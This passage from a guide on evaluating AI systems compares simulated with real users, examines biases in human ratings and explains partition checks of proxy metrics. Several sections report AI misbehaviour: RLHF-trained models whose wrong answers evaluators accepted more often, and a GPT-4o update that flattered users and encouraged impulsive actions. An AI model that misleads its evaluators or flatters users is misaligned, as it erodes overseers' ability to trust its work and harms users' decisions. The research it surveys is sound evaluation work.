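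The two studies also used different agents and treated their human data differently. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen the human conversations and dropped those in which participants had played their part badly. In the failed human conversations that Seshadri and colleagues examined, the user alone was at fault in 62% and the agent alone in about 24%. With simulated users, the figures were 40% and 49%. The screening by Zhou and colleagues therefore probably raised the success rate with people, and the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% might have been larger without it.

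Someone could test the role of regression to the mean by running the 18 tasks another fifty times each with the original simulator and comparing the results from real users with the new success rates. At the τ-bench paper's figure of $0.61 per conversation, this would cost about $550.

### Customers who disagree with the automatic check

After each conversation, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. People were therefore about as likely to report a success when the agent failed the check as when it passed.

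Some of that 70.6% of failures may have been real agent errors, because participants could not check the shop's records and might have been happy even if the agent had returned the wrong item. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations between GPT-4o and a simulated customer, they blamed the agent for 36 of them and found mistakes in the instructions for the other four. Some disagreements also come from correct refusals. An agent that refuses a change forbidden by the airline's rules passes the check, but the customer doesn't get what they wanted.

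The check can also be too strict, since it fails an agent that solves the problem in a way the test's designers didn't think of. This may matter more for newer agents, which make fewer obvious mistakes. A sensible next step would be for experts to read the disputed conversations and decide whether the agent solved the problem.

Developers sometimes also have the simulated customer rate the agent. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the participants. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18%.

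### The case for simulation

Simulated users cost less than real ones. In the study described below, a tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with a simulated student. Simulations are also fast and easy to repeat. A company can test two versions of its health chatbot overnight on the same thousand simulated patients, including patients with illnesses too rare for it to recruit enough real ones.

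There is also some evidence that simulated users agree well with real ones. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used one of nine language models for help with a maths problem or with writing a document. The people rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations and rated the assistants in them.

With a plain prompt, the simulated users were too wordy and too polite, as in τ-bench. The researchers therefore gave each one a profile of a real participant, including how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. They then averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of model and difficulty level or document type. The profiles raised the Spearman correlation between simulated and real users' ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

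Some of the remaining disagreement occurs even with real users. When GPT-4o rated the real tutoring conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83, and replacing the real students with simulated ones lowered the correlation by only 0.06. For documents, the drop was larger, from 0.89 to 0.70.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers extracted each profile from the same person's conversation with the assistant. If a tutor explains things badly, its student may ask for more clarification, and a profile that mentions this reveals something about the tutor. A company with a new chatbot would not have such conversations yet. Dou and colleagues also ranked 18 assistants with their simulators, including newer models that none of the participants had used, so people's ratings can't confirm that part of the ranking.

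The correlation for documents may also be easier to reach than it looks. People gave seven of the nine models similar ratings, and the exceptions were two small models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. If those two take the bottom six of the 27 places in both rankings, and the order is otherwise random, the expected correlation is 0.52. Most companies want to compare chatbots that are much closer in quality than the Phi-3 models were to the other seven.

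How well simulated users match real ones can also depend on how detailed the comparison is. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, asked 40 people to shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus and then built a simulated "digital twin" of each person. The twins matched their originals well on whether to buy something, with an F1 score of 0.9 (F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that were predicted). But twins that always bought something would get the same score if 82% of the shoppers bought something. Only about 2% of the shopper-twin pairs chose the same product. Two real shoppers with similar tastes might also rarely pick the same item from a huge catalogue, but the low match rate does mean that the twins can't predict what a particular person will buy.

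### Levels and rankings

The τ-bench studies show that simulated users can get an agent's success rate wrong by 10 points or more. For a company choosing between two chatbots, the main gap is that each study tested people with only one agent. An error that is the same for every agent wouldn't change the ranking, so the studies don't show whether relying on simulated users would lead the company to choose the wrong one.

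The bias may not always be so even. An agent that is good at drawing information out of terse customers gains little from that skill when simulated customers volunteer everything. A health chatbot that asks about missing symptoms would likewise be underrated if simulated patients described all of them in the first message. *SimulatorArena* provides more direct evidence on rankings. Its results for nine models were fairly good, but they concern people's ratings and mostly models that differ a lot.

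Developers still build benchmarks on simulated users. *T1-Bench* (2026) runs its conversations between customers and assistants without any people. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotions to its simulated users, which could correct some of their excessive patience. However, a model can also overdo the emotion. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a customer simulated by GPT-4o wanted to exchange some luggage and wondered whether they were cursed with bad luck, while the person with the same task simply asked if the exchange was possible.

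Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulation for fast, repeatable tests during development, but they advise repeating a smaller, varied set of the tasks with people. For the health chatbot, the company could run every new version on thousands of simulated patients, then test the old and new versions with real people on a few dozen cases. These should include cases where the simulated patients did well, because checking only the failures won't reveal where the simulated patients are too helpful. The company should also choose the cases using one set of simulated runs and take the simulated success rates from another, or regression to the mean will make the simulator look worse than it is.

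## When people's ratings are themselves a proxy

Evaluators usually check a proxy metric against people's ratings, but ratings can be wrong too. Patients may give a health chatbot five stars because it sounds confident, whether or not its advice is right. Some researchers therefore argue that human evaluation isn't a gold standard either.

### Mistakes in a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of a reply affects how many mistakes people find in it. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some replies cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers then checked each reply for seven types of error, and could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 replies themselves to estimate the true error rates.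 The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders. A company that relied on the crowdworkers would choose the assertive version, which by the researchers' count had about twice as many errors as the cautious one. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they found only about one in eleven of the errors in the assertive replies.

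The researchers' percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 replies per tone, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. But the gap between the two groups is too large to be noise. One likely cause is lack of time. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of replies and typically more than £13 an hour, which suggests they spent under three minutes checking two replies for seven types of error.

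Overall ratings are even less useful for measuring factual accuracy. In an earlier experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues had one group of people look for errors and another rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. That doesn't prove that confidence earns higher ratings, because good replies may also sound more confident. The cautious replies got the lowest ratings, but they also included many more refusals.

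### Training a model on approval

Ratings can become less reliable when developers train a model to get high ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly. In one task, a small model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In another task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could write their own tests.

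Training made people approve of the model's output more often but barely changed how often it was correct. Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the story questions, the share of these wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Some of the faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

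In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this effect came from flaws in the training setup. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, the model could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance.

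The replication repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the study with people. Its results are good evidence that the original experiment exaggerates how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. They don't change the finding that evaluators accepted many more wrong answers, even though they had the story in front of them and earned more for correct decisions.

The flawed setup also resembles a real situation. Patients who rate a chatbot's diagnosis usually don't know what is wrong with them, just as the reward model had no access to the story. A company that trains its chatbot on patients' ratings may therefore reward convincing explanations more than correct ones.

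### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how much a system helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each of 246 tasks.

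The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers did have some ability to judge time, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of almost 40%.

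Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the work feel faster, although the evidence for this is mixed. If this explanation is right, their opinions were a reasonable guide to how pleasant the tool was but not to how much time it saved.

This result applies to tools from early 2025 and to developers who knew large, complicated projects very well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that METR started in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

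METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Random assignment can't correct for tasks that nobody submits, so measured performance can be misleading too.

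A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), reduces this problem by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task and can't show how much AI helps compared with no AI, but a company that wants to replace an old chatbot with a new one needs this kind of comparison between two models.

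Self-reports from 2026 are much more positive. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. AI tools have improved a lot, so large gains are plausible, but the answers alone can't show how large they are. METR (2026) similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because it thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

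### Flattery that users like

A rating can accurately reflect that someone enjoyed using a system even though the system had a bad effect on them. This can happen with *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on advice about personal conflicts, in which people rated the quality of sycophantic replies 0.38 points higher and were 0.51 points more willing to use the chatbot again. They were also 1.08 points more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to repair the conflict by 0.53 points (with a margin of error of about 0.26).

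Some of these people may have been in the right, so less willingness to make peace isn't always harmful. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Still, a developer who compared the two kinds of chatbot only by ratings or by users' willingness to return would prefer the sycophantic one and never learn how it affected the conflict.

OpenAI made this kind of mistake in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number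 of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the A/B test included the same kind of ratings among its measures. A model trained to get more thumbs-up will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not it has become more helpful. The test involved real users with their own questions, so a realistic setting isn't enough to make an evaluation reliable if it measures mainly approval.

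OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, so we can't conclude that expert impressions should always overrule user data. It did commit to blocking launches over such concerns, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Those tests are new proxy metrics, but sensible ones, because people have already identified the failure they should detect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to let more users give direct feedback before a launch. That will help only if it asks them about more than whether they like the model.

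### Objections to user studies

Measuring what people do avoids some of these errors, but critics also have good arguments against user studies.

The most common complaint is cost. METR's first trial paid developers $150 an hour for tasks that took about two hours each, roughly $74,000 in total, and the researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand. Surveys can be expensive too. METR paid about 70% of its respondents an average of $200 each, or about $49,000. Recruiting members of the public, as the British trial of medical chatbots did, costs much less.

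The company needs more participants to detect a smaller improvement. If 44% of patients choose the right course of action with the old chatbot, it needs about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 59%, and about 1,600 for the same chance of detecting a rise to 49%. The cost of a user study can therefore justify skipping it for a small update, but not before releasing a health chatbot to millions of people.

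Ethical objections are serious when bad advice could injure someone. Researchers can reduce the risk by using invented cases, as in the British trial, or by having doctors follow the conversations, as in Google's study at a Boston clinic. Some experiments remain unacceptable, such as deliberately giving ill people a chatbot that recommends wrong doses. But a company that releases a chatbot without studying it first exposes far more patients to the same risk with less supervision.

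Poor replication comes partly from small samples and flexible analysis, which better design can fix. Changes in the technology are harder to deal with. METR's original developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster between its two experiments. Selection makes the second figure unreliable, but better tools probably explain much of the change. This part of the objection stands, so companies need to repeat important studies.

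The objection that people favour simple explanations applies mainly to studies that ask for opinions. A study that also measures decisions can show when people prefer the less helpful explanation, as the study by Buçinca and colleagues did. The bias is therefore a reason to measure people's performance rather than to leave them out of the evaluation.

The objection about faithfulness is valid. Suppose the chatbot recommends a doctor's visit and gives the patient's fever as the reason. Neither the patient nor a doctor can tell from the reply whether the fever actually influenced the model. To find out, researchers have to experiment on the model, for example by removing the fever from the message and checking whether the recommendation changes. These experiments test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but the company still needs people to find out whether it helps patients.

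### Which measurement suits which target

| Target | Suitable measurement | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, such as whether patients find the chatbot pleasant | Ratings from people who have used it | Treating satisfaction as proof of benefit |
| Usefulness, such as whether patients make better decisions | Measured performance, with random assignment | Unrealistic tasks, or people and tasks dropping out |
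| Correctness, such as whether a dose is right | Judgements by experts with time and reference material | Persuasive mistakes and disagreement among experts |
| Faithfulness of an explanation to the model | Experiments on the model | Assuming that a faithful explanation is also helpful |

When people rate correctness, time may matter as much as expertise. The evaluators in the story task were experienced readers, but they had only three minutes. The answer key they failed to match came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. When experts still disagree after careful thought, as the safety researchers who judged research proposals often did, a larger panel may only give a more precise measure of the majority opinion.

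### Designing a study that can be trusted

Tasks should resemble real use. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI made developers 56% faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Researchers should also define the tasks before deciding who gets AI. Otherwise, developers with AI might split their work into smaller pieces and appear to complete more tasks without getting more done.

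A pilot with a few people can reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. In their pilot, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each program they checked. A pilot for the health chatbot might show that participants paste the whole scenario into the chat, which would make the test much easier than real use.

Wen and colleagues hid which model produced each answer. They also never showed an evaluator the same question twice, because people might judge it better the second time. Having one group rate overall quality and another look for specific errors also helps, because Hosking and colleagues found that checking for errors changed the overall ratings.

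Many studies include attention checks, but these don't show that raters can judge the target quality. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers more than 97% of the time gave a lower rating to a reply that belonged to a different question, but people recruited the same way for the second experiment missed most of the factual errors. A company that wants to know whether its raters can spot dangerous advice should give them some replies with known mistakes and count how many they find.

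*Preregistration* means publishing the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis before collecting the data. Without this, researchers can easily find a result by trying many comparisons. If a new chatbot makes no difference and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown in their first trial and warned readers not to rely too much on any single piece of that evidence.

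The analysis should also take into account that several results from one person are not independent. Suppose 100 patients each have ten conversations with the same chatbot, and results from the same patient have a correlation of 0.2. For estimating the chatbot's average success rate, the 1,000 conversations are worth only

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 357

conversations with different patients. Researchers should report a confidence interval that allows for this, along with how many people dropped out of each group. If patients who get confused give up on the new chatbot more often than on the old one, comparing only those who finish will make the new one look better than it is.

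## Having annotators judge samples from parts of the data

The company behind the health chatbot can use a *partition check* to find out, without a user study, whether its LLM judge gives higher scores to replies that doctors consider safer. The company sorts the chatbot's replies by the judge's score, divides the sorted list into parts, and has doctors rate a random sample from each part without seeing the scores. If the judge's scores agree with the doctors' view of safety, replies from the higher-scoring parts should get better ratings.

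### The procedure

1. Name the target quality and turn it into a question that annotators can answer from the item alone. The company might ask whether a patient who followed the advice would be safe.
2. Score all the replies with the proxy and sort them by score.
3. Cut the sorted list into parts, such as fifths or tenths.
4. Draw the same number of replies at random from every part. People who choose examples by hand tend to choose clear ones, which makes the proxy look better than it is.
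5. Hide the scores and the names of the chatbots, and shuffle the replies.
6. Have several doctors judge each reply independently.
7. Average the ratings in each part, and test whether they rise with the score.
8. Compare the result with how well the doctors agree with one another, which is the human ceiling.

A rank correlation between scores and ratings summarizes the trend in one number, but the average rating for each part is usually more informative. Suppose doctors call 60% of the replies in the lowest-scoring fifth safe and about 90% in each of the other four. The judge is then good at finding bad replies but useless for choosing among the rest, and the company couldn't learn this from the correlation alone.

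### Which images look typical

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, ran a large check of this kind on images. They had five scores for how typical an image is of its class, and used them on handwritten digits (a dataset called MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). A program computes each score from the behaviour of trained models. An image counts as more typical if:

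- someone would have to alter it more before a model put it in a different class
- a model's output for it changes less after further training on other images
- a group of different models agree more closely about it
- those models are more confident about it on average
- a model still recognises it when developers add a lot of noise during training, which stops the model from memorising single examples.

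To find out whether people's judgments of typicality match the scores, Carlini and colleagues recruited 400 evaluators online. Each evaluator saw grids of nine random images from one class and picked either the best image in every grid or the worst in every grid. The researchers mixed in questions with known answers and removed the few people who failed them. They then found where each chosen image ranked on each score and counted how many choices fell in each tenth of the ranking.

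The evaluators assessed over 100,000 images. The form had 30 screens with nine images each, so they made about 12,000 choices if everyone finished it.

In this design, the researchers draw the images first and divide the ranking into parts afterwards. Because the grids do not depend on any of the scores, the same choices can test all five scores and a sixth invented later. However, evaluators spend much of their time on unremarkable images from the middle of the ranking.

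The evaluators' choices correlated with all five scores. For example, when they picked the worst digit, 25% of their choices came from the tenth of images that were easiest to push into another class. Random picking would give 10%, and the maximum is about 61%, because about 39% of random grids contain no image from that tenth. If typicality and the score were jointly normal and people always picked the least typical image, 25% would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.4. The score therefore reflects something people see, but it misses a lot.

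To measure how well any score could match human choices, Carlini and colleagues also showed identical grids to 50 evaluators. The evaluators agreed 80% of the time on the worst image but only 27% of the time on the best one, and chance agreement is 11%. Corrected for chance as in kappa, the figures are 0.78 and 0.18. Disagreement among people is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why the score missed so many of the worst digits. People agreed so little on the best images that a weak result there would be poor evidence against the score. Evaluators who test a proxy among the best items should also measure how often annotators agree on those items.

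The wording of the question also matters. Carlini and colleagues describe the task as choosing the most or least *representative* image, but for the worst image they asked people to pick any picture that did not show the named class or, if there was none, the one hardest to recognise. A sharp photograph of a very odd aeroplane is unrepresentative but easy to recognise. Some images were also mislabelled, such as a 9 among the 3s, and people can easily agree that such an image is the worst. The study is therefore better evidence that the scores can find bad images than that they can find good examples of a class.

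### Forty research proposals

*Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used LLM judges to score research proposals from 1 to 10. AI agents had written the proposals, alone or in teams. To check the judges, the researchers drew 20 proposals with scores up to 6 and 20 with higher scores. Two graduate students with experience in AI research scored all 40 with the same rubric. Their scores differed from the judges' by less than half a point on average, and the researchers concluded that the judges were reliable enough to replace people in large experiments.

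They then used the judges to compare thousands of proposals from different kinds of teams. One judge's overall scores averaged 7.75 for agents working alone, 7.73 for teams of early-career agents, 8.32 for teams with a leader and 8.52 for teams from several disciplines. All four averages are in the high tier, so a check that compares proposals on either side of 6 provides little evidence that a judge can distinguish a 7.7 from an 8.5. The students also reviewed mainly proposals by single agents, so the check hardly tested whether the judges were equally accurate about proposals by teams.

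Chen and colleagues have better evidence for their main claim, that teams write better proposals than single agents. Reviewers who did not know the source compared 40 pairs of proposals, each pairing one from a single agent with one from a team, and preferred the team's proposal in 87.5% of pairs. This result doesn't depend on a proxy, but the finer conclusions, such as the value of senior agents, still depend on the LLM judges.

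### What the two ends of a ranking hide

The problem with checking only the items with the highest and lowest scores is easy to calculate. Suppose the proxy score and quality are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.4, and an annotator judges only items from the top and bottom tenths by score.

The top tenth starts at a score of 1.28 and has an average score of 1.755. Average quality is therefore 0.4 × 1.755 ≈ 0.70 in the top tenth and −0.70 in the bottom tenth. Within either tenth, the score has a variance of only 0.17, and quality has a variance of

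0.4² × 0.17 + (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.87

The correlation between tier and quality in the annotator's sample is then

0.70 / √(0.70² + 0.87) ≈ 0.60

while the correlation between score and quality within the top tenth is

0.4 × √0.17 / √0.87 ≈ 0.18

A proxy whose true correlation with quality is 0.4 looks fairly good in a check that leaves out the middle of the ranking, because the sampled scores differ much more than scores normally do. The same proxy is nearly useless for ranking the best items. Scores within the top tenth hardly differ, so almost all the variation in quality there comes from things the proxy misses.

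The table shows how often the item with the higher score is really the better one.

| Two items drawn at random | Higher score is better |
|---|---|
| One from the top tenth, one from the bottom tenth | 86% |
| Both from the whole dataset | 63% |
| Both from the top tenth | 55% |

The top row applies to a company that wants to remove the worst replies. The bottom row applies to a company that already has a set of good replies and wants the best of them. A check of the two extremes would badly mislead the second company.

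A reader who sees only the correlation between tier and quality, c, can convert it back. For top and bottom tenths of equal size and normal data, the correlation in the whole dataset is

r = c / √(3.08 − 2.25c²)

With c = 0.60, this gives r = 0.40.

Annotators can still find out whether a proxy has any relation to quality by comparing a few items from each extreme. With 20 items from each end, an annotator would detect a correlation of 0.4 almost every time, but with 40 items drawn at random from the whole dataset, they would miss it about one time in four. Failing this check is therefore more informative than passing it. If doctors can't tell the top tenth from the bottom tenth, the company should probably stop using the judge.

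To learn more from a pass, the company should include the middle parts and look separately at the trend within the top part. If it plans to select the highest-scoring replies, it should also sample a narrow part at the very top. Suppose again that a judge is exactly right except that it adds 10 points to one reply in 1,000. Those replies all rank at the top. Doctors who read 40 random replies from the top tenth have a 33% chance of seeing at least one of them. If they read 40 from the top hundredth, the chance is more than 98%.

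### Five hundred items in seven hours

A check across the whole range can still be quick. In *SPLITS! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale*, Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2025) had a language model make over 23,000 guesses about how groups of Reddit users talk. One guess was that Jewish users who discuss healthcare use words like "screening" and "proactive" more than Catholic users do. They wanted to find guesses that were both true and surprising, so they computed a *triviality* score as a proxy for how obvious each guess was. The score measures how close the guess's words are in meaning to words that define the group, such as "synagogue" or "rabbi".

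They first dropped the guesses that the Reddit posts did not support, then drew 500 of the rest at random. Nine annotators rated how unexpected the guesses were from 1 to 5, with three annotators for each guess. The ratings took about seven hours in total, or about 17 seconds each.

The rank correlation between triviality and unexpectedness was −0.38. The researchers hoped for a negative correlation, since trivial guesses should surprise people less. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.74, so with perfectly reliable ratings the correlation would have been about −0.44. Noise in the ratings therefore explains only a small part of the proxy's weakness.

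Caplan and colleagues called a guess promising if all three annotators rated it 3 or higher, and 135 of the 500 guesses met this standard. They report how many promising guesses a researcher would find at several cut-offs in the ranking, which shows how many are in each part.

| Part of the ranking | Promising guesses out of about 50 |
|---|---|
| Least trivial tenth | 24 |
| Second tenth | 22 |
| Third tenth | 21 |
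| Fourth tenth | 18 |
| Fifth tenth | 15 |
| Each of the other five, on average | 7 |

The proxy is useful for splitting the guesses in half, since a researcher who reads only the less trivial half will find 74% of the promising ones. But the differences among the first three tenths are so small that they could easily be due to chance, and even in the least trivial tenth, about half of the guesses are not promising. The calculation above, which used nearly the same correlation, gave a very similar pattern.

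### Cases where two metrics disagree

Random sampling wastes annotators' time when a company wants to know whether a new metric is better than its current one. Suppose two LLM judges prefer the same reply in 90% of pairs. In those pairs, a doctor's opinion can't show which judge is better, because both are right or both are wrong. Out of 200 random pairs, only about 20 would help the company decide.

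Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, therefore looked for disagreements. They studied *rerankers*, models that reorder search results to put the most relevant documents first. The standard metric for rerankers uses existing labels, mostly from people, that mark which documents are relevant. Many relevant documents have no label, and the metric counts them as irrelevant. Their new metric gets its labels from an LLM judge, which compares documents with one another and checks each one against five yes-or-no criteria.

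Each test case compared two rerankers on one query. The researchers sampled 221 cases in which the two metrics had disagreed on the winner and 90 in which they had agreed. Three annotators graded the top five documents from both rerankers in random order, without seeing the existing labels, the scores or which reranker had chosen each document. The reranker favoured by the grades of more annotators won.

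In the 185 contests where exactly one metric agreed with the annotators, it was the new metric 72.4% of the time. Chance would give about 53%, because the standard metric produces more ties and so has fewer opportunities to match them.

Some contests included an off-topic document as an attention check, and Schmidt and colleagues discarded the review of any annotator who graded it above zero. Both metrics scored these documents as irrelevant, so removing careless annotators could not favour either metric.

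The result can't show how often either metric is right in ordinary use, because the sample contains far more disagreements than usual. In the example with two LLM judges, suppose that doctors agree with both judges on 85% of the pairs where the judges agree. On the other 10% of pairs, they agree with judge A 70% of the time and with judge B 30% of the time. The 40-point difference between the judges shrinks to 4 points over all pairs (83.5% against 79.5%). To get the figure for ordinary use, the company has to sample the agreements too and weight each kind of pair by how common it is.

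The data from Schmidt and colleagues confirm that both metrics are less accurate when they disagree. They measured how often each metric's labels ranked a document that annotators found useful above one they did not. The standard metric's labels did this 72% of the time in contests where the metrics had agreed and 62% where they had disagreed. For the new metric's labels, the figures were 93% and 90%.

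For someone who wants to use the new metric, the most useful result is that annotators agreed with it far more often when the score difference between the two rerankers was large. When the difference was at least 0.20, annotators agreed with the metric's choice in 96.8% of contests. When it was below 0.02, they agreed in only 47.2%, no better than chance, so Schmidt and colleagues advise treating such small differences as ties. With the standard metric, annotators agreed in only 53.1% of contests even when the difference was 0.20 or more, although the way the sample was chosen probably makes this metric look worse than it usually is.

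The new metric's scores also correlated with the annotators' average grades at 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 that the researchers estimate a second panel of annotators would have reached. This is an excellent result, but the conditions were favourable because the annotators answered four questions deliberately worded to echo four of the LLM judge's five criteria. The check therefore shows that people and the LLM apply a similar rubric in a similar way, but it is weaker evidence that searchers would choose that rubric themselves.

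### Sorting within questions or across them

Schmidt and colleagues also show that the way an evaluator sorts the items matters. Their LLM judge compares documents within a single query, so its raw scores rank those documents but are not on a common scale across queries. Each query's average raw score correlated with its average human grade at only 0.54. When the researchers used the yes-or-no criteria to put all queries on one scale, the correlation rose to 0.80, even though the order of documents within each query did not change.

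A company that uses its LLM judge to pick the best of several replies to the same question should therefore sort the replies to each question separately. If it sorts them all together, the top part may consist mostly of replies to easy questions. Doctors would rate these replies as safe whatever scores the judge gave them, so the judge would pass even if it could not distinguish good replies from bad ones to a given question. Sorting all the replies together is appropriate if the company wants to flag the most dangerous replies anywhere in its data.

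### Items built to mislead the proxy

A random sample may contain no example of a rare weakness. Researchers who suspect a weakness can build items in which the proxy and the target quality conflict. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) did this in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* for metrics that score how well a generated image matches a prompt, because they suspected that such metrics give higher scores to images of familiar subjects.

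In one example, the image should show an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The incorrect image shows a cat, which most people consider a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. A metric passes if it gives the cockroach image the higher score.

Roy and colleagues produced 45,400 such pairs with image generators. Two other models checked that each image matched its own description. The researchers also confirmed that the correct and wrong images were about equal in visual quality, since a metric might otherwise have failed just because the wrong images looked better. Six annotators then judged 900 of the pairs without knowing which image was meant to be correct. The researchers already knew the right answers and mainly wanted to confirm that people could see them. The table shows how often a majority of the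 annotators chose the correct image and how often some of the metrics rated it above the wrong one. The "People" column is for prompts about people of different religions, nationalities and sexual orientations.

| | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ProtoScore | 95% | 91% | 98% |

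CLIPScore, a widely used measure of how similar an image is to a text, did much worse than chance, which is strong evidence that familiar subjects raise its scores. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures, and a judge that gives round numbers may often produce ties.

Despite these figures, CLIPScore may still be right about most images, because every pair in the test makes the familiar subject the wrong choice, and in ordinary data the familiar subject may usually be right. A test with specially built items shows that a weakness exists, but a random sample is needed to measure how much it matters in practice. For the health chatbot, the company could pair short, safe replies with long, polished replies that contain one dangerous mistake. If the judge rates the long ones higher, the company should find out how often real replies are both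 long and dangerous.

Developers can also train a metric to pass such a test. Roy and colleagues trained ProtoScore on pairs of the same kind, and it chose the correct image more often than the annotators did, but its choices agreed with theirs only weakly (κ between 0.18 and 0.23). For objects, the low κ mostly follows from the two accuracy rates. If a metric picks the correct image 98% of the time and people do so 82% of the time, κ can't be much higher than 0.18, even if their choices overlap as much as possible. For animals, κ could have been about 0.70, so ProtoScore and people mostly failed on different pairs. Roy and colleagues present ProtoScore as a first attempt at a remedy, not a general replacement for other metrics. That seems right, because a high score on pairs like the ones it learned from is little evidence of how well it would judge other kinds of images.

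### What a pass allows

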